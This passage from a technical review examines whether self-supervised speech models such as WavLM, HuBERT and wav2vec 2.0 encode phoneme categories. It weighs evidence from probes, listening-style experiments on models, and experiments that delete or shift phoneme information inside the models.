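This is evidence against one fixed code per phoneme, because a frame of /d/ also contains a good deal of information about the sounds around it. A small example shows how that could produce Hallap and colleagues' results. Suppose that /d/ and /g/ differ by 2 along a direction for the current phone, while a following /i/ and /u/ differ by 3 along a direction for the next phone. Let X be the /d/ of "di", A the /d/ of "du" and B the /g/ of "gi". X is closer to B, at a distance of 2, than to A, at a distance of 3, so the test counts an error. If all three come before /i/, the distance from X to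 A is 0 and the error disappears. A linear probe that uses only the current-phone direction gets every case right. In WavLM, the vectors for neighbours are shorter than those for the current phone, so most comparisons should be correct even when the neighbours vary, and most are.

The same study also suggests that the model has something like segments, which critics of phonemes might not expect. The directions change over at phone boundaries, and they would have no reason to if the transformer simply blended everything within a fixed distance. The model seems to keep each sound separate from the next, even if it never treats all the /d/s alike.

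How much of this could come from the labels? Choi and colleagues used TIMIT's boundaries to pick the central frames, and a perfectly smooth change might also produce a crossing near the boundary. Let similarity to a vector run from −1 when the feature is absent to 1 when it is present. Going from the middle of a voiceless phone to the middle of a voiced one, the "current" curve climbs from −1 to 1. The "next" curve drops from 1 to about 0, since the sound after that could be of either kind. If both change at a steady rate, they meet where

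−1 + 2t = 1 − t

which is two thirds of the way along. The boundary is halfway, if the phones are equally long. With phones of 83 milliseconds, the curves would therefore cross 14 milliseconds after it, which is less than one frame. The crossing point is weak evidence of a switch.

The shape of the curves is better evidence. Choi and colleagues plotted one TIMIT sentence in full, and the similarities often changed in steps that lined up with phones. They also tested feature analogies on frames from different points in and around a phone. For WavLM, the success rate stayed high throughout the phone and dropped in the neighbouring phones. HuBERT showed the same pattern on TIMIT but less clearly on the other languages, and wav2vec 2.0 did poorly on both.

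Another possible source is that certain sounds tend to follow others, so the previous phone helps predict the current one. Suppose a representation contains only the current phone's voicing, scored 1 or 0, and 90% of phones after a voiced consonant are voiced, compared with 80% after a voiceless one. The formula for v₋₁ would still give a vector of length 0.1, even though the representation contains nothing about the previous phone. But that vector would point in the same direction as the one for the current phone, so this simple version of the explanation can't account for the right angles.

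Choi and colleagues compared eight features, which don't include place of articulation. A supposed vector for the previous phone could therefore consist largely of differences in the *current* phone's place of articulation and still look unrelated to all eight. Near-orthogonality is also common by chance in a large space. For two random directions among WavLM's 1,024 dimensions, the cosine typically has a magnitude of about 1/√1024, or 0.03.

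Choi and colleagues don't report a control for sound sequences or results from an untrained network. They could control for sequences by calculating the previous-phone vectors from frames of [d] alone, or by replacing every frame with one fixed vector per phone and seeing how much of the structure remains. Their acoustic baselines are a partial check, because they used the same labels and sentences but their analogies worked only for the current phone. However, the baselines weren't very good at the current phone either.

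Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same directions in a detector that places a phone boundary wherever a frame's features change suddenly. It missed 57% of the boundaries between two vowels or between a vowel and a sound like /w/, where they suspect the change is more gradual. It also wrongly split 20% of stops but only 4% of vowels. WavLM's segments may therefore follow events such as a stop's closure and release, as HuBERT's discrete units do. Adding the current frame's information about the previous phone raised the detector's score only from 77.6 to 78.7 on TIMIT and from 72.7 to 73.3 on VoxAngeles, where 100 is perfect.

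### Allophones or neighbours

Some effects of context are regular enough for linguists to list as allophones, such as the different /t/s of "tap", "stop" and American "butter". Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment*, looked for such allophones by sorting the examples of each phoneme into 32 clusters. Their recordings had no allophone labels, so they used the kinds of sound on either side as a stand-in and calculated

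I(cluster; neighbours) / H(neighbours)

which is the share of the uncertainty about the neighbours that knowing the cluster removes. WavLM and XLS-R, a multilingual model, both scored higher than MFCCs and spectrograms, and Choi and colleagues conclude that speech models capture allophonic variation better.

The absolute scores, some of which exceed 0.7, are hard to interpret. If a phoneme had 100 examples, each with a different combination of neighbours, H would be log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Thirty-two clusters of about equal size would then remove 5 bits, for a score of 0.75, even if the clusters were random. The acoustic features scored lower on the same recordings, so sample size can't fully explain why the models scored higher, though clusters closer to equal size would also raise a model's score.

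A larger problem is that WavLM's frames contain information about the next phone, so its clusters could reflect neighbouring sounds even if the speaker pronounced every /t/ the same way. A high score may therefore reflect this context rather than sensitivity to allophones. To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether the [tʰ] of "tap" falls closer to the [tʰ] of "tea" than to the [t] of "stop", which is followed by a vowel more like the one in "tap".

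Choi and colleagues used the clusters to score the speech of people with speech disorders and of language learners, by measuring how unusual each sound was for its phoneme. On four of five datasets, this beat the other methods they tried, including ones that treat each phoneme as a single group. Layers with more information about neighbouring sounds gave better results until they reached about 0.72 on the measure above, after which results stopped improving. The researchers suspect that the additional information about neighbouring sounds is no use for judging pronunciation.

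### Triphones

Engineers dealt with context long before self-supervised models. Many speech recognisers of the 1980s and 1990s used triphones, which are separate models of a phone for each pair of neighbours. The /d/ between /s/ and /i/ was a different unit from the /d/ between /s/ and /u/. Forty phonemes make 64,000 (40³) triphones, far too many to learn separately, so engineers merged those whose contexts had similar effects.

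Choi and colleagues suggest that speech models may have independently learned a structure like that of triphone systems. A triphone system needs a separate unit for every combination of previous, current and next phone. If the models have one direction per phoneme in each position, they can represent any combination by adding three directions, so 40 phonemes would need only 120 directions.

HuBERT's clusters look more like the context-specific states of older speech recognisers. Poli and colleagues sorted HuBERT's frames into 500 clusters and first replaced each frame with the centre of its cluster. ABX error was 3.84% when the neighbouring sounds matched and 7.34% when they varied. They then kept only the cluster numbers, so that any two different clusters counted as equally far apart, and the errors rose to 12.23% and 30.00%. They infer that each phoneme is split across several clusters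 according to context. Two clusters of /d/ lie close together in HuBERT, but with only the numbers kept, they count as being as far apart as a /d/ and an /s/. In December 2025, *SpidR*, by Poli, Luthra and colleagues, still described the units from speech models as closer to those older context-specific states than to linguistic units.

Engineers built phonemes into the older recognisers. Every unit for /d/ carried the label /d/, and a pronouncing dictionary spelled words with that label regardless of the neighbouring sounds. HuBERT's clusters have numbers instead of phoneme labels.

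## Listening experiments run on speech models

In ordinary recordings, a consonant's acoustics, its neighbours and its phoneme label nearly always vary together, so a probe could be using any of them. Psychologists separate them by constructing sounds, such as a series that changes step by step from "l" to "r". Some researchers now play sounds like these to speech models. By keeping a sound the same while changing what comes before or after it, they can test whether a model treats it differently depending on context, which a probe's accuracy on ordinary speech can't show.

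### Between "l" and "r"

English words can start with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but not "sr". In an experiment by Massaro and Cohen, people were more likely to hear a sound between /l/ and /r/ as /r/ after /t/ and as /l/ after /s/.

De Heer Kloots and Zuidema adapted a listening experiment for wav2vec 2.0 in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024). They made the syllables "lih" and "rih" with two synthetic voices, put the same "t", "s" or "v" in front of each, and blended each pair in steps from 0 (/l/) to 10 (/r/).

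They began with a version of the model fine-tuned to transcribe English and compared the probabilities it gave to the letters L and R. R became more probable than L at step 4 when the sound followed "t", but not until step 6 when it followed "s".

A purely self-supervised model doesn't output letters, so they also compared its representation of each sound with its representations of the two ends:

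sim(X, R) = 1 − D(X, R) / (D(X, R) + D(X, L))

where X is the average over the frames of the sound, L and R are the averages for the clear /l/ and /r/, and D is cosine distance, or 1 minus cosine similarity. The score is 0 at the /l/ end and 1 at the /r/ end.

In the fine-tuned model, the bias appeared around the fourth transformer layer and lasted until the output. A weaker bias appeared at the fourth or fifth layer of the self-supervised model. Fine-tuning on text therefore strengthens the bias but isn't necessary for it. Neither an untrained copy nor a model trained on non-speech sounds showed a clear bias.

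De Heer Kloots and Zuidema also trained linear probes to distinguish /l/ from /r/ in TIMIT words. The probes were 90–99% accurate on the trained models and 62–71% accurate on the untrained ones. The trained group apparently includes the non-speech model. If so, a probe was at least 90% accurate on a model with no clear English bias, and ordinary probing would not have revealed the difference found in the listening experiment.

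The bias doesn't require phonemes, though. Suppose a model estimates where a sound lies between 0 and 10 by giving three quarters of the weight to the sound itself and one quarter to what usually follows the previous sound. If the usual value is 8 after [t] and 2 after [s], then

step 4 after [t]: ¾ · 4 + ¼ · 8 = 5
step 6 after [s]: ¾ · 6 + ¼ · 2 = 5

Both sounds end up exactly in the middle, which matches the experiment because I chose the weights and usual values to fit it. This model has learned which sounds tend to follow each other in English, but it has no boundary between /l/ and /r/.

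A speech model that shares one bias with English speakers may not share others. People are usually better at telling apart the sounds of their own language. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) reports that earlier tests found no such effect in HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0 models trained on clean speech.

### "Clean pan" and "cleam pan"

Speakers often pronounce "clean pan" as "clea[m] pan" because they close their lips early for the [p]. Linguists call this assimilation. Listeners usually hear "clean" anyway. The case is useful because the phone is [m] but the phoneme is usually analyzed as /n/.

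In *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024) gave such phrases to a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned for English transcription. The speaker had deliberately pronounced a full [m], both where assimilation occurs naturally ("clea[m] pan") and where it doesn't ("clea[m] spoon"). They used 16 words with changes of this kind, each in three sentences per condition.

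In the transcriptions that Pouw and colleagues list, the recogniser restored the original consonant in 36 of 48 natural cases (75%) and 19 of 48 unnatural ones (40%). The following sound clearly matters, but so does the word containing the consonant. The recogniser restored "clean", "own" and "green" every time, whatever came next, and never restored "tan", "sad" or "plain". It also did somewhat better on word pairs that were common in its training transcripts. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because "mad brother" never occurs in those transcripts and the recogniser still transcribed it correctly in all three sentences.

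"Cleam" isn't a word, so the recogniser may just have been replacing it with the nearest real one. Pouw and colleagues then tried sentences in which both versions are words, such as "I think a quick ru[m] picks you up", where the speaker could have meant "rum" or "run". The recogniser restored the original consonant much less often, though still a little more often when the next sound allowed assimilation. Adding "It's best to start the day with a burst of activity" before the sentence made no difference, although a sentence like this made people consider "run" in the original experiment. The recogniser seems to rely on the next sound and on which words exist, but not on what the previous sentence means.

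The team trained two-way probes on TIMIT, for example /n/ against /m/, to see where the change happens inside the model. When the recogniser output "clean", the probe favoured [m] in the early and middle layers and /n/ in the later ones. When it output "cleam", the probe favoured [m] throughout.

The later layers treat an [m] as an /n/, which is better evidence of something like a phoneme than high accuracy on ordinary speech is. However, the recogniser also has to output the letter "n", so those layers might represent spelling. The self-supervised version, trained without text, gave similar results except in its last layers, which makes spelling a less likely explanation.

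Pouw and colleagues then used an intervention to find the cue. The recogniser had transcribed one recording of "thi[m] packet" as "thin packet" and one of "thi[m] leaflet" as "thim leaflet". While it processed the "leaflet" recording, they replaced some of its internal activity with activity from the "packet" recording. Each transformer layer has a part that processes every frame separately. Replacing that part's output in an early layer, for seven frames around the [l] of "leaflet", was enough to change "thim" to "thin". Replacing it for the whole word had no greater effect, so the cue is local. It may still span more than one phone. Seven frames last about 140 milliseconds, while the average phone in TIMIT lasts 83, so the replacement probably included parts of the neighbouring sounds.

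### Mandarin tones

In Mandarin, Tone 3 is low and Tone 4 falls from a high pitch. After a tone that ends high, speakers start Tone 3 higher than usual, which makes it more like Tone 4. Listeners compensate for this, so they tend to hear a pitch contour between the two tones as Tone 3 after a high ending and as Tone 4 after a low one. When they hear the syllable alone, their answers fall in between.

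In June 2026, Kirby, Krehan and Gubian tested for the same effect in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*. They took two-syllable sequences from 40 speakers and changed the pitch of the second syllable in 14 steps from Tone 4 to Tone 3, which gave about 13,700 continua. They ran these through a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 1,000 hours of untranscribed Mandarin and a version fine-tuned on 178 hours of transcribed Mandarin. They used the same similarity measure as the /l/–/r/ study, and linear probes trained on Tones 3 and 4 in ordinary speech. On ordinary speech, the probes were 82% accurate in the convolutional layers and up to 99% accurate in the higher transformer layers.

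| Measure | Self-supervised only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | No compensation in any layer | Small shift in later layers |
| Probe, with a preceding syllable | Some compensation | Some, most human-like in layer 8 |
| Probe, syllable alone | Not human-like | Strong bias towards Tone 4 |

Even the fine-tuned model's similarity scores did not match the human pattern. People respond similarly after Tones 1 and 2, which both end high, and differently after Tone 4, which ends low. The model's scores were similar after Tones 2 and 4 and different after Tone 1.

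Kirby and colleagues conclude that self-supervised training may not be enough for some kinds of compensation. They suggest that tone is harder for models than /l/ and /r/ because pitch also depends on the speaker's range, the sentence's intonation and nearby consonants, so an unusual pitch contour has many possible causes.

The results for syllables played alone are the hardest to interpret. Kirby and colleagues point out that the probes were trained on syllables inside whole utterances, so an isolated syllable was unlike anything in their training data. Many speakers also end Tone 3 with a rise before a pause, but none of the test sounds had this rise. The bias towards Tone 4 may therefore come from the probe or the recordings rather than from how the model represents tones.

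The probes also showed a mild effect of context on the output of the convolutional layers, which have little access to the previous syllable. The syllables came from natural speech, and those recorded after different tones may have differed in ways that changing the pitch did not remove. Some of the probes' apparent compensation may therefore have come from these differences in the recordings.

### What a two-way choice does to an intermediate sound

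A probe trained on Tones 3 and 4 can only divide its probability between those two labels, so it has no separate output for a sound halfway between them. Suppose the model's representation changes at a constant rate from one end of the continuum to the other. A linear probe's score also changes at a constant rate, say from −8 to 8. The usual conversion from scores to probabilities gives Tone 4 a probability of 4% at 30% of the way along, 50% in the middle and 96% at 70% of the way. The curve looks like a switch between categories even though the representation changes steadily.

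The probe's training makes this worse. When two classes are easy to separate, larger weights reduce the training loss and also make the curve steeper. If the researcher records only the more likely label, as Kirby and colleagues did, each sound counts fully as one tone or the other.

A speech recogniser's output letters can mislead in the same way. For some sounds in the middle of the /l/–/r/ continuum, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema found that the most probable character was neither L nor R. They compared only L and R because Massaro and Cohen's listeners had the same two options. This makes the experiments comparable but hides which character the model rated most probable.

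Apfelbaum and colleagues criticise the interpretation of steep curves in human experiments for similar reasons, but they do not object to using two-way choices to measure whether a boundary moves with context. In models too, the boundary's shift from step 4 to step 6 is informative even if the steepness of the curves is not.

Avoiding probes doesn't solve the steepness problem, because the similarity measure produces S-shaped curves of its own. For small angles, cosine distance is roughly proportional to the square of the angle. If a representation turns steadily from L to R, then after a fraction s of the way

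sim(X, R) ≈ s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

This gives 6% at a fifth of the way and 94% at four fifths.

*Ganong-like lexical effects and categorical bias in neural ASR*, an undergraduate thesis by Dawid (2026), applied this measure to sounds between /t/ and /d/. Averaged over layers, the fitted curves had a steepness of 0.72 for Whisper and 0.59 for a self-supervised wav2vec 2.0. Dawid describes Whisper's structure as more categorical. But a steady change over the same 11 steps would produce a steepness of roughly 0.9, so neither average shows that the model has categories. The averages don't rule categories out either, because irrelevant differences between the sounds flatten the curve. Dawid also notes that Whisper's representations still change gradually.

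The main target of the thesis was the Ganong effect, in which people hear an ambiguous sound as whichever consonant makes a real word ("dash" rather than "tash", but "task" rather than "dask"). A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 showed a 0.7-step shift in the expected direction in its last layer, but a shift in the opposite direction in the layer before. The test used only two continua from one speaker, so the results are very little evidence for or against the effect.

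### When similarity and probes disagree

Kirby and colleagues' similarity scores showed no compensation in the self-supervised model, while their probes showed some. One possible reason is that the probe did the compensating. Suppose the model stores the starting pitch of a syllable as p, and separately stores q, which is 1 if the previous tone ended high and 0 if it ended low. Tone 3 starts at 4 after a low ending and 6 after a high one, and Tone 4 at 8 and 10. In ordinary speech, the best way to tell the tones apart is to correct the pitch for the previous tone, and a linear probe can learn to do that:

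score for Tone 4 = p − 2q − 6

A syllable that starts at 7 scores 1 after a low ending, so the probe classifies it as Tone 4. After a high ending it scores −1, and the probe classifies it as Tone 3. People tend to give the same answers, but the model has only kept the two pieces of information the probe uses and has not adjusted anything.

The opposite error is also possible, because the similarity measure can miss compensation that did take place. Suppose the model stores raw pitch on a scale from 0 to 10 and also a tone value from 0 to 1, which it corrects for context. Tone 3 is (0, 0) and Tone 4 is (10, 1). A sound in the middle is (5, 0.5) without correction and (5, 0.2) with it. Using squared distances, which cosine distance approximates for nearby vectors of equal length, the corrected sound's similarity to Tone 4 is

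25.04 / (25.04 + 25.64) ≈ 0.494

compared with 0.5 without the correction. The tone value has moved by nearly a third of its range, but the similarity has hardly changed. As in the earlier example with /d/ and /g/, a large number swamps a small one that a probe could easily read.

Real speech models have some dimensions with much larger values than others. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found "rogue dimensions" with exceptionally high average values in wav2vec 2.0. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) measured the cosine similarity of random pairs of representations, which would average close to 0 if the representations were spread evenly across all directions. The average was at least 0.2 in every layer of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper. Choi and colleagues (2026) found that all the similarities they measured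 approached 1 in the later layers of wav2vec 2.0, but not in WavLM.

The measure is a ratio of two distances, so a large dimension that never changes would do little harm, because it adds nothing to either distance. A large dimension can distort the measure if it varies for reasons unrelated to tone. Kirby and colleagues made the ends of each continuum from the same source syllable as the sounds between them, which should have removed many such differences, though not the difference in raw pitch.

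The measure can detect context effects that move the middle of a continuum relative to its ends, but it also misses effects that move the whole continuum. This is because they compared each sound with the ends of its own continuum, apparently with the same syllable in front. Suppose that after a high tone the model subtracts 2 from every value on a scale from 0 (Tone 3) to 10 (Tone 4). The middle sound moves from 5 to 3, but the ends move to −2 and 8, so it is still halfway between them and its similarity score stays the same. A probe with a fixed boundary at 5 would now classify it as Tone 3.

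Researchers could test whether the probe or the model compensates for the previous tone by training a probe only on syllables that follow a tone with a low ending. The previous tone's ending would hardly vary in training, so the probe would not need to learn a correction for it. If the probe's boundary still shifted after a high ending, and in the same direction as human listeners' boundaries, the model's own representation of the tone would probably have shifted.

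For /l/ and /r/, the evidence that the bias is in the model itself is already stronger. The similarity measure showed a bias in the self-supervised model without any training on phoneme labels, so the bias could not have come from a trained probe. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema's probes also showed some bias in that model, but they were trained on real English words, where /r/ often follows /t/ at the start of a word and /l/ never does, so they could have learned part of the bias from those words.

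## Removing or shifting phoneme information to test its use

Unlike listening experiments, which change the sound that goes into a model, interventions change the model's representations. If a speech recogniser uses phoneme categories to transcribe speech, deleting the phoneme information partway through the network should make its transcriptions worse.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced this kind of test in *Amnesic Probing*. They worked with text rather than speech, and asked whether BERT uses grammatical information, such as parts of speech, when it predicts words. Their procedure has five steps:

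1. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the model's representations.
2. Delete from every representation whatever the probe responds to. For a probe with a single direction w, the edited representation is h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w, which makes the probe's score w·h′ equal to 0 for every word.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, delete its directions too, and continue until no probe beats guessing the most common label by more than a point.
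4. Pass the edited representations to the rest of the model and measure how well it does its usual task.
5. Repeat step 4 after deleting the same number of random directions, since deleting anything at all might do some damage.

The table shows how often BERT's output layer predicted the right word. Before any deletion, accuracy was 94%, because BERT's input included the word in this version of the experiment.

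| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted (of 768) | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
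| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Deleting information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for random directions. Deleting phrase boundaries did not lower accuracy, although a probe could identify them with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, as in its training, deleting the starts of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion, but with only six properties, they could have detected only a very strong one.

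The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. The deletion left only 30 dimensions, and deleting dimensions at random did 94% as much damage.

Elazar and colleagues added another control for information that is only correlated with the label. They gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. If performance recovers, losing the label is enough to explain the damage. Performance largely recovered for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%, so deleting grammatical relations had removed other useful information too.

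### Choosing the directions

The directions a probe uses are not always the right ones to delete. Suppose a model stores two numbers for each frame. The first is v + n, where v is 1 for voiced sounds and 0 for voiceless ones, and n is the level of background noise, which is unrelated to voicing. The second is n alone. The best linear probe for voicing subtracts the second number from the first, which gives v exactly. Deleting the direction it uses, (1, −1), leaves the sum, v + 2n, from which a new probe can still partly recover voicing. A second round would delete the sum too, removing all the remaining information, including the noise level.

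A better choice is the difference between the average voiced frame and the average voiceless one, which is (1, 0). Deleting this direction removes the voicing in one step and leaves the noise level, n. LEACE (2023) builds on this idea by making the smallest change that gives every class the same average. Once the averages are equal, no linear probe can get a lower loss on those data than one that always gives the same answer.

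In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) compared five ways of finding phone directions in HuBERT's 11th layer. They chose the directions using one set of recordings and tested them on others. The directions from a linear probe contained almost all of the phone information, but a new probe could recover much of it from the remaining dimensions. A researcher who deleted only the first probe's directions might see no effect and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use phone information. LEACE worked best overall, but some phone information remained in new recordings, where LEACE's guarantee doesn't apply.

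### Removing phonemes from HuBERT

In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (September 2026), Huo and Dunbar removed phoneme information from HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 to see what information remained. Probes can identify words in these models, but a word is also a sequence of phonemes ("cat" is /k/, /æ/, /t/), so a word probe might only be detecting phonemes.

They ran about 8,200 different words from English audiobooks through the models and labelled every frame with its phoneme and its word. Next, they fitted a regression that predicts a frame's representation from its phoneme label. The prediction is roughly the average of all frames with that label, and they subtracted it:

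r = h − m(y)

where h is the frame's representation, y its phoneme label and m(y) the estimated average for that phoneme. The table shows how accurately a linear probe could then identify phonemes in HuBERT. Always guessing the most common phoneme would score 0.116.

| Layer | Before | After | After, without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional | 0.46 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Transformer 1 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
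| Transformer 5 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Transformer 10 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Transformer 12 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

Accuracy fell to between 27% and 29% in every transformer layer from 3 to 11. Probes for words still worked well. Their accuracy varied across layers much as it had before, peaking at just over 90% in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0.

A frame carries information about neighbouring phonemes, which might be enough to identify the word even after the current phoneme is removed. Huo and Dunbar therefore also subtracted an average for each three-phoneme sequence. Accuracy dropped considerably in most layers. In the best layers, it fell for words of three to six phonemes but stayed well above the 50.3% that a probe would get by predicting the most common word for each three-phoneme sequence. Huo and Dunbar conclude that the models encode words partly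 independently of local phonemes, but acknowledge that the models might only be combining phonemes over longer stretches.

Removing phonemes also slightly helped an algorithm that searches for words without using labels. Its score improved from 0.508 to 0.463, where 0 means that all the recordings it groups together have the same phonemes.

In the first row of the table, phonemes became easier to identify after their removal, with accuracy rising from 0.46 to 0.78. A procedure that only deletes information shouldn't raise accuracy, but this one can because it looks up the correct label of each frame to decide what to subtract. Suppose one of the model's numbers is 5 in every frame, whatever the phoneme, but the estimated average is 5.01 for /d/ and 4.99 for /g/. Subtraction leaves −0.01 in every frame of /d/ and 0.01 in every frame of /g/, so a probe can now use a number that contained nothing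 about the phoneme to tell the two apart perfectly. It is unclear whether errors in the estimated averages caused the rise in HuBERT, and accuracy fell from 0.51 to 0.35 in wav2vec 2.0's last convolutional layer.

The last column gives the results when Huo and Dunbar did not first rescale each dimension to the same mean and spread. They suggest that the probe used differences in the spread of each phoneme's values. Those differences can't fully explain a score of 1.00. If a linear probe's output is positive for every /d/ and negative for every /g/, its average outputs for the two phonemes must differ, so the subtraction can't have made the phonemes' averages equal.

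Huo and Dunbar attribute part of the remaining accuracy to short words. When they estimated the averages, they left out words made of a single phoneme, such as "I", because removing that phoneme would also have removed the word. If the vowel of "I" differs consistently from the same vowel in "time", subtracting an average computed from words like "time" doesn't remove that difference. When they included the single-phoneme words, accuracy fell below 0.16 in the first ten transformer layers of both models.

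Even then, the method removed only linearly decodable phoneme information. If a probe can still identify the word in 90% of frames, and the longest phoneme of a typical word takes up 40% of it, then identifying the word and guessing its longest phoneme would be right about 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4). That is more often than the linear phoneme probe was right in most layers. The later layers of a transformer could combine information in this way.

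The study also edited stored representations and gave them to new probes and a clustering algorithm. It didn't run the edited versions back through HuBERT, as amnesic probing requires, so the results can't show whether the model's later layers or predictions depend on phonemes.

### Removing the speaker

In an earlier study, *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) used a similar method to remove speaker information instead of phoneme information. They tested two versions of CPC and a related model, APC, which also learns by predicting upcoming sound. For each of 40 speakers, they averaged all the frames, then found the directions in which these averages differ and removed those directions.

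| | Speaker error | Phone error | ABX error, different speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large CPC | 0.5% → 82.3% | 25.2% → 25.4% | 4.11% → 3.77% |
| Small CPC | 10.2% → 84.7% | 36.5% → 37.2% | 8.10% → 6.73% |
| APC | 15.5% → 85.5% | 36.3% → 36.8% | 9.83% → 9.24% |

After speaker information was removed, the probes could hardly identify speakers but identified phones almost as well as before. ABX error fell because distances between sounds no longer reflected differences between voices. Speaker and phone information evidently lie mostly in separate directions, so deleting one does little damage to the other.

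The deletion was less thorough for new speakers. When Liu and colleagues used directions from 251 other people, a probe on the large CPC still identified the right speaker 34% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. In 2026, Naowarat and colleagues found the same problem with HuBERT, even with directions from 1,172 speakers. They also found that deleting as many as 500 speaker directions, out of HuBERT's 768 dimensions, had little effect on a phone probe's performance. Phone information therefore seems to be spread widely enough to remain in a fraction of the space. These studies measured the effects with probes and ABX tests, not with the models' own predictions.

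### Edits inside running recognisers

In *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024) used LEACE to delete the speaker's gender at each layer of two recognisers before passing the result to the next layer. In the early layers, a probe could recover gender almost completely after one more layer. A nonlinear probe showed that some of it had survived the deletion in a form that linear probes can't detect. The last two layers did not recover it.

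On audiobooks, the word error rate of the wav2vec 2.0 recogniser rose only from 2.76% to 2.77%. HuBERT's rose from 2.07% to 2.90%, which is 40% more errors, although Krishnan and colleagues call the effect slight. They did not compare this with deleting random directions, so the increase could come from losing gender information or from deleting any part of the representation.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) includes that control in its tests of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, two language models that accept speech. Deleting the directions that predict the text of the speech made performance collapse on tasks that depend on the words. Deleting random directions lowered Ultravox's performance by only 4.0% on sorting news by topic and 1.5% on judging sentiment. But in Qwen2-Audio, deleting acoustic information also damaged the text information, so the two overlap in that model.

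The edits closest to phonemes come from *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (Yanuka, Giryes and Alper, 2026), which studied two recognisers that transcribe many languages into phonemes. When someone switches from French to English mid-sentence, these recognisers often write a French "r" where the speaker used an English one. Yanuka and colleagues suspected that the recognisers estimate the language from the whole recording and then favour that language's phonemes.

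To test this, they found the 15 directions that separate the averages of 16 languages. They took recordings in one language, A, and replaced that part of every frame with the average for another language, B:

h ← h − proj(h) + proj(c)

where proj keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the 15 language directions, and c is the average for language B. Because the recogniser then processed the edited frames as usual, its transcription shows the effect directly.

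Shifting the representations towards language B reduced recognition of phonemes that exist only in language A by 86–88%, while recognition of shared phonemes fell only a quarter to a third as much. The shift also introduced phonemes that exist only in B, at a rate of 7.3 per 100 phonemes in one recogniser and 4.6 in the other. A shift towards a third language introduced almost none of these, and shifts of the same size in random directions had little effect.

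These unusually good controls show that the recognisers' choice of phoneme depends on an internal estimate of the language, but not that phonemes are categories inside the recognisers. Yanuka and colleagues contrast the recognisers, which replace whole phonemes, with bilingual people, whose pronunciation shifts slightly around a language switch. But a recogniser can only output whole phoneme symbols, so even a gradual shift from an English "r" towards a French one would look like a sudden replacement.

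They made the same edit in a model that produces speech, where a gradual shift could be audible. But they measured the result by having one of the recognisers transcribe it, which again turned the sound into symbols.

*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) describes edits to individual phonemes in a network that reads a word and repeats it. Partway through, the researchers added the difference between two phonemes' vectors to the network's state, scaled to suit the phoneme's position in the word. If the edit replaces the /n/ of "ant" with /s/, the network should output "ast". Edits failed more often when the new word broke the sound patterns of English. But the network's input is a string of symbols from a set of 42 phoneme symbols, so the researchers supplied the categories. The design would be more informative in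 a model that takes sound as input.

Other edits to running recognisers have practical aims. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026) is about reducing errors for groups of speakers whom recognisers serve poorly. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) tries to stop Whisper from transcribing words when nobody is speaking.

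No one seems to have run the most direct test yet, which is to delete or shift phoneme directions inside a recogniser that takes in sound and measure what it then transcribes. In 2024, Pouw and colleagues changed "thim" to "thin" by swapping the whole output of a network component, which contains much more than a phoneme. Swapping the parts that process each frame separately produced a similar pattern in several other examples, but swapping the parts that move information between frames gave less consistent results. Choi and colleagues shifted voicing and other features in WavLM, but they listened to the result through a vocoder and did not test a recogniser.

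### What damage would show

Even if someone ran the missing test and the recogniser made far more errors with phoneme directions removed than with random directions removed, this would not show that the recogniser uses phonemes. A model without any phoneme categories could produce the same result.

For example, the earlier model uses voice onset time, v, only as a continuous quantity. Deleting everything that linearly separates /b/ from /p/ would delete v and badly damage the model's predictions. A researcher who put the boundary at 50 milliseconds instead of 30 would also delete v and do the same damage.

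The problem is worse with 39 phonemes, because their averages also differ in loudness, voicing and resonance, and making the averages equal removes much of that acoustic detail. It also makes the averages equal for any two groups of phonemes. One deletion removes all 275 billion two-way groupings, so researchers can't tell from the damage which of them the model was using.

Random directions are also a lenient control because they probably contain considerably less of the variation in a representation than phoneme directions do. The averages of 39 phonemes span at most 38 directions, and 38 random directions out of 768 contain about 5% of the variation on average. Yanuka and colleagues' approach is fairer because it matches the size of the change.

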